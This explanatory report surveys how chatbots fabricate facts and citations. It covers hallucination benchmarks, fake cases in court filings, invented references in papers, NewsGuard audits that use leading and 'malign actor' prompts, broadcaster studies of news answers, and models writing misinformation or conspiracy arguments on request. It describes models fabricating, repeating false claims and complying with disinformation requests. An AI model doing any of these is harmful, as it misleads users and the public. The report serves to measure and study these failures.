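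Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this kind with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It reports three figures for each model:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. An abstention costs nothing.
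- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partly or not at all.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) with an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67. The difference between the two implies that it answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly. The table shows how much the rate depends on what those wrong answers are divided by.

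| Wrong answers as a share of | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| All questions | about 12% |
| Questions answered either rightly or wrongly | about 13% |
| Questions not answered correctly | about 57% |

Fable 5.2's 57 percent hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, is how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. The share of its answers that are false is less than a quarter of that figure.

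Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4 percent, so it answered at most about 4 percent of the whole test wrongly. But its net score is at most 64, so it got no more than about two thirds of the questions right. Fable 5.2 gives more correct answers, while Gemini 4 Argon is much better at declining to answer questions it would otherwise get wrong. Which model is preferable depends on how serious a wrong answer would be for the user.

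A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 percent. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the previous version of the test, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent.

The leading models seem to be improving. On the previous version of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67 percent and a net score of 43, so it answered about 24 percent of the questions wrongly, twice the share for Fable 5.2 on the current version. The change in questions is unlikely to explain the improvement, because Artificial Analysis removed ones that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

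Developers' own published figures are harder to interpret. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its post at first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the figure dropped to 2 percent within hours and later went back to 4.2. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2 to 9.4 percent and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and the test run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that Astra's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, doesn't even give the number of test questions. Astra had a lower rate than its predecessor in both sets of figures, but outsiders can't tell what a rate of 4.2 percent means without seeing the questions.

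Short questions also test only one fact at a time. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead asks for an overview of about 200 words that must include three particular facts. A question about the actor Robin Williams, for example, asks for his occupation, place of birth and children. The software picks subjects at random from a knowledge graph (a database that stores facts as links between people, places and things), so developers can't train a model on a fixed list of questions.

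KGHaluBench grades the reply in two steps. It first compares the text with a description of the subject to see whether the model is writing about the right person or thing. It checks the three facts only if the text passes. This separates replies about the wrong person from replies about the right person that get a detail wrong, such as the birthplace. A model that declines to answer earns one point out of three.

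The automatic grading introduces its own errors. Robertson and colleagues found that the first step agreed with human judgement 79 percent of the time and the second 88 percent. That may be accurate enough to compare models whose rates differ widely, but it is not accurate enough to establish that a model's true rate is 4 percent rather than 8.

### Questions about things that do not exist

Fabrication is easier to grade when every question is about something that doesn't exist, because any substantive answer is then fabricated. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built such a test. They cut up real technical terms and names of events, places and works, then recombined the pieces into phrases such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". They discarded every phrase that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, which left 62,411 invented ones.

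They tested six open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on the full set. On average, the models fabricated in 33.4 percent of cases when asked what a phrase meant, but 16.2 percent when asked whether it existed. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Google's Gemma 3 12B put it in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave it a second name.

The gap suggests that the models often have enough information to doubt a phrase but don't use it unless the user questions whether the phrase exists. "What does X mean?" implies that X exists, and the models tend to answer as if it does. A user may therefore get a more reliable answer by first asking whether X exists.

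But the assumption in the question can't be the whole explanation. "When did X originate?" also assumes that X exists, yet some models fabricated least on such questions. The table gives fabrication rates for four models on a subset of the invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
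| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 33% | 12% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning leaves more room for a plausible answer than one about a date or place. The phrases themselves may also contain clues to a meaning. One phrase, "levamisole dermatitis", combines the name of a drug with the term for skin inflammation, so a model can put together a definition from the parts, but nothing in the phrase indicates a year.

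Newer and larger models did not always fabricate less. Gemini 3.6 Flash fabricated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four kinds of question about terms, although it did better on names of events and works. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama gave a meaning for 51 percent of the invented terms, about twice the rate of the 8-billion-parameter version. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

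Because every phrase in PhantomBench is invented, a model that always abstained would get a perfect score. Jung and Gonen therefore also asked about real things, and found that the models that abstained most on invented phrases also tended to abstain more on common, real ones. They also checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 17 percent contained a false claim about something related.

Few people ask chatbots about entermolecule chemistry, but the results may also apply to questions about rare real terms. Across models and question types, abstention rates for invented phrases correlated closely with those for rare real ones (0.78, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) and much less with those for common ones (0.31). A model that defines a nonexistent disease may well also make up a definition for a real one that rarely appears in its training data.

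### Court filings

Fabrications also turn up in documents that people have submitted or published. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in 2023 whose brief was full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material in legal filings. It had 712 entries in late December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

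Most of the decisions in the database involve people without a lawyer, but others involve lawyers, an expert witness in Germany and a judge in Colombia. In Indiana, a plaintiff who had cited a nonexistent case got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained more fabrications.

The number of cases now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and considers the total small. That explanation is plausible, although UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent.

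The fall may be smaller than it looks. The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390. If they go by the date of the decision, the other 944 decisions in the database are from earlier years. That is over 200 more than the database contained at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have found many of them after that. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise in the same way, and the fourth quarter was little more than half over.

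The count also depends on which cases the database includes. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database omits fake citations that nobody noticed, that a judge ignored, or that a lawyer corrected before filing. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

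Lee (2026) uses a looser rule in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, which includes suspected and disputed cases. The tracker reached 100 entries in October 2026. Lee puts 64 percent of them in a category made up mostly of people without a lawyer, and 18 percent in one for lawyers and their firms. He points out that this doesn't show that either group makes more mistakes, since nobody knows how many filings each prepared with AI.

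That missing number is the main obstacle to working out a rate. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in 2026 in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection. If use is close to that level elsewhere, a few hundred decisions a quarter are a tiny share of the filings written with AI. The number of decisions could also rise even as the models improve, because more people use them.

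### Scientific papers

Scientific papers are easier to survey because researchers can check millions of reference lists automatically. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN hold preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds mostly published medical and biological articles.

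A reference that matches nothing in a database may be invented, but it may also be a misspelt title or an obscure report. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the overall share of unmatched references rather than classifying each one. They used the share before ChatGPT, when language models could hardly have been the cause, as a baseline and attributed any later increase to AI fabrication. The unmatched share was stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from the middle of 2024.

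By August 2025 the increase was 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers in the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year.

The rates were higher in fields and papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing, as one would expect if chatbots were responsible, though something other than AI could have caused part of the increase. The estimate is probably too low because it counts only references with nonexistent titles. It leaves out real titles with made-up authors, a mistake that Topaz and colleagues found to be common.

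Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, which suggests that authors accept a chatbot's references without looking up each one. One exception is an article on urinary surgery in which Topaz and colleagues, in an earlier audit, found that 18 of 30 references were fabricated.

Peer review catches few invented references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and estimate that 85 percent of the invented references were still there. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) cites a scan by GPTZero, a company that makes detection software, which found 50 submissions to the AI conference ICLR with invented references that reviewers had not flagged. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites another analysis, which classed 66 of 100 hallucinated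 references in 53 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, as complete inventions.

### From a test to everyday use

Models released in 2026 invented about a third of the references that Topaz and colleagues asked for, but fewer than 2 in 100 references in the archives that Zhao and colleagues studied appear to be invented. Both figures can be right because authors find most of their references without a chatbot, may let the chatbot search the web, and remove some of the invented references before they post a paper. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat rates from direct tests as an upper limit on the rate in the literature.

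What a chatbot is asked for also affects the measured rate. *Biomedical Reference Generation* demanded a complete reference every time, which pushes a model to produce one. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) notes that previous studies had all explicitly asked for citations, and adds a control condition that does not. A rate measured when citations are requested is a poor guide to how often a chatbot fabricates them when a user only wants a paragraph tidied up.

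Another reason closed-book tests are harder than ordinary use is that their makers tend to remove questions most models get right. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26 percent of SimpleQA's questions wrongly. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that, in real ChatGPT conversations with web search switched on, 4.8 percent of responses from the larger gpt-5-thinking contained at least one major false claim. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, questions, web access and unit of counting all differ.

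Counting errors per response instead of per claim can by itself change the error rate considerably. For o3, an older OpenAI model, the same chart shows that 12.7 percent of individual claims were false, while 22.0 percent of responses contained a major error. A typical response made eight or nine claims, so even a modest error rate per claim can leave a sizable share of responses with errors.

The average fabrication rate over all conversations does not apply to each user. Many people ask about things that appear thousands of times in the training text. Jung and Gonen's results suggest that someone who asks about a rare disease or an obscure legal term faces a higher risk of fabrication, and that person is also less likely to notice a wrong answer.

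## Falsehoods repeated from the web

Chatbots can fabricate falsehoods, but they can also repeat other people's, either from their training text or from a page they retrieve. The two routes need different tests, because a popular myth in the training text may be decades old, while a false story about a war on a retrieved page may be only a few hours old.

### Misconceptions in the training text

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA in 2021 to test whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. One asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds (they pass through your digestive system). An answer counted as truthful if it stated nothing false, so "I have no comment" passed.

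The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a human. Larger models generally did worse. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was truthful about 17 percentage points less often than a related model with 125 million. The larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions of the same form, which suggests that they had learned the myths along with the facts. The researchers had tried about half of the questions on GPT-3 first and dropped most of those it got right, so the 58 percent does not measure how often GPT-3 is truthful about misconceptions in general.

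Later models showed that post-training, and not only size, can affect whether a model repeats a falsehood. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the pretrained model was only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but that post-training brought a large improvement. The test has also become less informative, because its questions and answers have been online since 2021 and newer models may have learned them. If a model has learned them, a high score is weak evidence of how it handles misconceptions outside the test.

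NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, who found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. Retrieval matters more for claims newer than the training data.

### Unreliable pages

A false story from June 2025 shows how retrieval can go wrong. During the war between Israel and Iran, social media users posted a screenshot from the flight-tracking website Flightradar24 with a plane icon above Iran. They claimed that a Chinese military cargo plane had switched off its transponder and secretly flown into Iran. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, checked the flight numbers and found that the flights belonged to Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline, and that none had landed in Iran or crossed its airspace. Cargolux and Flightradar24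 confirmed this.

By then Britain's *Telegraph* and Australia's News.com.au had carried the story. Talbot and Olson work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether Flightradar24's data showed that China had sent cargo planes with military aid to Iran. Six stated as fact that it did. An automated X account belonging to the chatbot company Perplexity also posted that "multiple credible reports" confirmed the landing.

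In a sense it was right about the reports. NewsGuard itself rated News.com.au 100 out of 100 for reliability and the *Telegraph* 75. A chatbot that used only highly rated news sites could still have repeated the story. To find the truth, NewsGuard had to look up the flight history and email Flightradar24, which is more than a chatbot does when it summarises search results.

Chatbots are more likely to repeat falsehoods when reliable pages are scarce. Euronews (2025) quotes NewsGuard on "data voids where only the malign actors offer information", and propagandists plant some pages so that chatbots will find them. According to NPR, a working paper by Wack also found that AI tools are wrong more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. In NPR's test, Anthropic's Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a false story than when it succeeded.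 That is a correlation from one chatbot and 30 questions, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

A chatbot that searches the web can also give a wrong answer when no page is false. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a study by Mirac Suzgun and James Zou, who asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories. Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39 percent of them, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough, and in 33 percent it had answered from a page on a related but different subject. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always gave the right answer.

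One question was about the share of the world's merchant mariners who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7 percent, but the chatbot found an English-language industry website that gave 10 to 12 percent, and answered 10. That answer was wrong for a question about the article, but it is not a clear case of a repeated falsehood, because sources can legitimately differ on such a figure.

### NewsGuard's audits

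NewsGuard tested in 2023 how readily chatbots would write false stories on request. Since July 2024 it has run regular audits of how they handle false claims in the news. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* explains the method. Analysts choose ten false claims that are spreading online and put each one to every chatbot in three ways, which makes 30 prompts per chatbot:

- An "innocent user" asks a neutral question about the claim.
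- A leading prompt assumes that the claim is true and asks for more details.
- A "malign actor" tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

The analysts then classify each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. A non-response is a refusal or a statement such as "I do not have enough context to make a judgment". An answer that repeats the claim and only urges caution counts as misinformation.

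NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35 percent of their answers in August 2025, up from 18 percent in August 2024. Over the same period, the share of questions they didn't answer fell from 31 percent to zero. NewsGuard says the rate of false claims rose because the chatbots had gained web search and stopped declining questions about the news, so they answered from whatever they found, including propaganda.

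Every answer falls into one of three classes, so the same figures imply that debunks rose from 51 to 65 percent. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges this in its press release, which reports that a broader "fail rate" that includes non-responses fell from 49 to 35 percent. Whether the chatbots got worse therefore depends on how a refusal compares with a false answer. A false answer is usually worse, because it misinforms the user instead of leaving them uninformed. Among the prompts that the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26 to 35 percent. Part of that rise may have come from prompts on difficult subjects that they would previously have declined.

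August 2024 is also a favorable starting point. In the first audit, one month earlier, 90 of 300 answers (30 percent) contained misinformation, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*. NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a rate of 40 percent, and its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives 20 percent. Comparing July 2024 with July 2025 would show that the rate had fallen by a third.

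| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Non-response | Debunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Swings of this size are to be expected when an audit tests only ten claims. Each claim accounts for a tenth of the audit, so replacing one that every chatbot debunks with one that every chatbot repeats raises the average by ten points. If the share of answers repeating a claim typically varies by 25 percentage points between claims, the average of ten claims would vary by about 8 points by chance (25/√10), and the difference between two audits by about 11. On that assumption, a rise of 17 points is only weak evidence of a trend. There is much stronger evidence that non-responses disappeared, since they fall steadily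 across the later audits in the table.

The figures for single chatbots come from even smaller samples, with 30 prompts per audit. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Inflection's chatbot gave false answers to 57 percent of prompts and Perplexity to 47 percent. Claude and Google's Gemini had the lowest rates, though Gemini's had risen in a year from 7 to 17 percent, or from two false answers to five. NewsGuard asked all ten companies for comment, and none responded.

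NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28 percent for January 2026. This audit covered 11 chatbots, including the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which was not among the ten tested in August 2025. NewsGuard tested the same 11 again in May 2026, but its public summary gives no rate, so the available figures don't show whether chatbots improved during 2026.

### Objections and replies

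Critics object that NewsGuard's leading and malign prompts provoke the falsehoods it counts. The malign prompts are the bigger problem for measuring how often chatbots mislead people, because a user who asks for misinformation and gets it has not been misled. A chatbot that obeyed every malign prompt and debunked the claim in every other answer would score 33 percent, close to the average for August 2025.

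NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls these prompts "a feature, not a bug", because some people come to a chatbot to confirm what they already believe and others use chatbots to produce propaganda. Both points are true and justify testing all three kinds of prompt, but they don't justify averaging the results. At least some of the failures do affect neutral users. Six of 11 chatbots got the question about cargo planes wrong, even though it did not assume that the story was true.

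People who repeat a NewsGuard audit later sometimes get different results. NewsGuard says this is because it tests claims in the month they are spreading, and chatbots start to cite fact checks once these appear. This explanation is plausible, but it means no one can check an old audit by running it again. NewsGuard instead offers researchers newer claims and prompts to test.

The company also has a commercial interest in the results. According to its press release, its data are used to "fine-tune and provide guardrails for generative AI models", and evidence that chatbots handle false claims badly helps sell such data. The published answers about its method don't address this. This conflict of interest doesn't prove that the audits are wrong, but it makes independent results more valuable.

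NPR's test is a partial check on NewsGuard's audits. NewsGuard supplied 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies, and put them to six chatbots in July 2026, but NPR's journalists graded the answers. NewsGuard asked a neutral question and a leading one about each claim, and used no malign prompts. On average the chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time, and NPR's headline said that they "did surprisingly well". NewsGuard's audit of July 2025 found the same debunk rate, 75 percent, even with malign prompts. The two organisations differ in tone largely because they expected different results. NPR reports that Wack, who has tested some of the same chatbots with similar claims, found failure rates in a similar range.

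NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed this test when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. A pro-Russian network had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI did mention, in its sixth paragraph, that it had found no official confirmation. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses in the study gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare in normal use.

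NPR also put the questions to search engines for comparison. Its journalists counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false claim. By a comparable standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries that some search engines put above their links failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, unlike Microsoft Bing's. People who switch from chatbots to traditional search will therefore not necessarily see fewer false claims.

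### Languages other than English

Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, ran NewsGuard's audit in seven languages. The rates include non-responses.

| Language | False answers and non-responses |
|---|---|
| Russian | 55% |
| Chinese | 51% |
| Spanish | 48% |
| German | 43% |
| English | 43% |
| Italian | 39% |
| French | 34% |

English ranked in the middle, so the chatbots did better in some other languages. Sadeghi and colleagues attribute the poor results in Russian and Chinese to state-controlled narratives and lower-quality sources in those languages.

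The Stanford study supports this indirectly. On multiple-choice questions about ordinary BBC stories, the chatbots averaged 89 to 91 percent accuracy for five of the six BBC services, including the Russian one. If they can answer ordinary news questions from the BBC's Russian service about as well as those from its American one, their trouble in the NewsGuard audit probably had more to do with the pages about disputed claims than with the language.

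Hindi was the exception, at 79 percent, and every model did worst in it. The chatbots had trouble finding the right pages for Hindi questions, and the site they cited most often was the English Wikipedia. All the questions came from servers in the United States, which may have made the chatbots more likely to find English pages.

### Neutral questions from fact-checkers and broadcasters

The British charity Full Fact avoids the objection about leading prompts. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models shortly before publishing their article, and again afterwards. In the first five months they found 39 major errors. In one, ChatGPT, Grok and a Gemini model treated a fake picture of a broken aircraft window as real.

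The 39 errors can't be turned into a rate because Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions. Each error is also a list entry that can cover up to four models. Not all of them are repeated falsehoods. One Gemini model wrongly said that real footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated. ChatGPT said that a video of a fire in Glasgow showed a particular street in Tel Aviv, and gave a date when an Israeli outlet had supposedly first posted it. The false claim that the fire was in Tel Aviv was already circulating, but the supporting details look fabricated.

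A published correction helps only if the chatbot finds it and gives it enough weight. When asked again after Full Fact published its article on the aircraft window, every model that had been wrong gave the right answer. With a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, Grok and one Gemini model answered correctly based on the fact check, but two other Gemini models still treated the picture as real.

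OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used a channel for software developers, not the products most people use. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves, which could well have made the pictures harder to identify. Google said that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the claims when the company retested them. But Google retested them after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online, so the retest doesn't show what Gemini's users would have read on the first day.

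Full Fact's later report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, was more reassuring. Every day for ten weeks, staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions, from simple matters of fact to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They graded the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots presented old information as current, and gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The questions covered subjects that have official pages, whereas the earlier trial used claims so new that nobody had yet corrected them.

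The largest study of news answers comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions from their audiences. They told each chatbot to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers. According to the resulting report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common problem was sourcing (31 percent of answers), followed by accuracy (20 percent) and missing context (14 percent).

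An answer can be entirely true and still have a significant sourcing problem, such as citing no source, so the 45 percent is not a rate of false answers. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, about twice the rate of any other chatbot, but nearly all of that gap came from sourcing. All four chatbots had significant accuracy problems in between 18 and 22 percent of their answers.

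Retrieval can go wrong even when a user tells the chatbot which source to use. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini took its answer from one of the broadcaster's satirical segments and presented the jokes as fact. Listeners knew the segment was comedy, so the falsehood originated with Gemini.

The BBC had run a smaller version of the study six months earlier. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent between the two studies, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31 to 25 percent. In the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the broadcasters said they were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no further round seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect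 public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still relying on the 2025 figures in July 2026, although developers had replaced many of the models by then.

### Why the results differ

| Test | Questions | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Ten false claims, with neutral, leading and malign prompts | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 35% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false claims, with neutral and leading questions | Anything short of a clear debunk | About 25% |
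| Stanford HAI, February 2026 | Multiple-choice questions on the day's BBC stories | A wrong choice | 12% |
| EBU and BBC, May and June 2025 | 30 questions from audiences | A significant accuracy problem | 20% |

The choice of questions alone can change the measured rate of problems several-fold. In the broadcasters' study, 9 percent of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 48 percent of answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. NewsGuard and NPR use only questions about claims that have already fooled people, so their rates should be higher than the rate for news questions in general.

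The clearest evidence that a user's wording matters comes from the Stanford study, in which Suzgun and Zou inserted one false detail, such as a wrong name, into questions about American and Canadian news. Four leading models that had scored 88 to 96 percent on ordinary questions scored from 19 percent (GPT-5) to 70 percent (Grok 4) on the altered ones. People often misremember details, so a test with only accurate questions will make chatbots look more reliable than they are in practice.

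A chatbot's error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out the false detail 80 percent of the time but chose the right answer only 55 percent of the time, so it would score much higher if graded on whether it challenged the falsehood than on its final answer. Multiple choice also makes the task easier, since accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percent when the chatbots had to write their own answers.

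### Outdated answers

In late May 2025, the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the pope was, and it named Francis, who had died in April. Gemini and Copilot made the same mistake for the Dutch broadcaster NOS. Outdated information was among the most common accuracy problems in the broadcasters' study. A chatbot's training text may end before the change, or the chatbot may retrieve an old page. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a 2006 article.

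Such answers are false, but they don't quite fit the definition of a repeated falsehood, which requires a false claim already in circulation. The 2006 article was presumably accurate when the BBC published it. The chatbot described a real trial but dropped the date that made the statement true, much as Bard may have dropped a qualification from a headline about the Webb telescope. Similarly, the answers that Full Fact criticised for applying one nation's rules to the whole United Kingdom omitted where those rules apply.

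A workable test is whether the claim was false when the source published it. If it was, the chatbot repeated a falsehood. If the claim became false later, the chatbot made the error by presenting old information as current. Blocking unreliable websites would not prevent outdated answers drawn from an old BBC article. A chatbot can also give an outdated answer when it has the newer information. Copilot's answer to NOS named Francis as the current pope and then gave the date of his death.

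## Disinformation written, planted or built in by people

Some false chatbot answers serve somebody's purpose, unlike Copilot's mistake of naming a dead pope as the current one. A user can ask a chatbot to write a falsehood, an outsider can publish misleading pages in the hope that chatbots will draw on them, and the company or government that controls a chatbot can slant its answers. A user who requests a false article aims it at other people, whereas planted pages and slanted answers mislead the chatbot's own users.

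### Falsehoods written on request

In January 2023, NewsGuard asked ChatGPT to write about each of 100 false narratives from its catalogue, and the chatbot, then running on GPT-3.5, produced false content for about 80. In March, GPT-4 did so for all 100 and, as 9to5Google noted, debunked none. In April, Google's Bard produced "misinformation-laden essays" on 76 of the 100 narratives, according to The Star's *Google’s Bard writes convincingly about known conspiracy theories* (2023). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran a separate test and got falsehoods from Bard on 78 of 100 topics, according to Fortune.

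NewsGuard repeated its test in August 2023, when GPT-4 wrote 98 of the 100 falsehoods and Bard 80. Brewster and Sadeghi (2023), in *Red-Teaming Finds OpenAI’s ChatGPT and Google’s Bard Still Spread Misinformation*, concluded that the companies had made no progress in six months. The differences from the earlier results, two narratives for GPT-4 and four for Bard, could easily be chance, so they don't show that Bard got worse either. NewsGuard pointed out that OpenAI had announced GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content. That figure was evidently a poor guide to how the model would handle false news.

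More recent models differ widely. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for or against the theory, and in most experiments allowed it to lie. An automated fact check rated 91 percent of the theories false. The table shows what four leading models did when told to argue for the theory.

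| Model | Argued for the theory | False share of its claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of these conversations and refused in 15.6 percent. With its normal safeguards in place, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had complied 97 percent of the time, as often as a version whose safeguards the researchers had removed. OpenAI therefore seems to have changed something between the two models. The results for the other three models show that greater capability alone doesn't produce this restraint. All four models now have successors, which may behave differently.

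The best public evidence of what propagandists actually do with chatbots, which compliance tests don't show, comes from developers, who can see how the accounts they ban have used their products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes four covert influence campaigns. One involved a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who in October 2025 asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user had it polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports by this user described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models that the operators ran themselves.

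In another campaign, probably from Russia, a user had ChatGPT write long articles on African politics. Many appeared on African news sites under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a Norwegian-trained academic. OpenAI found his name on 53 articles but found no credible evidence that he exists.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate invention, a research institute supposedly based in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars as its experts and published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles the site credited to experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT only for social media posts promoting the site.

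In all these cases, people ran the campaign and the chatbot did some of the writing, editing or translating. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that groups running such campaigns mostly add AI to their existing routines and often use several companies' models. Some have begun to automate more. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), people running accounts that posted as invented Americans and Chinese immigrants also asked ChatGPT for code to manage their profiles on several platforms. OpenAI sees only activity on its own products, so a group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers is unlikely to appear in these reports.

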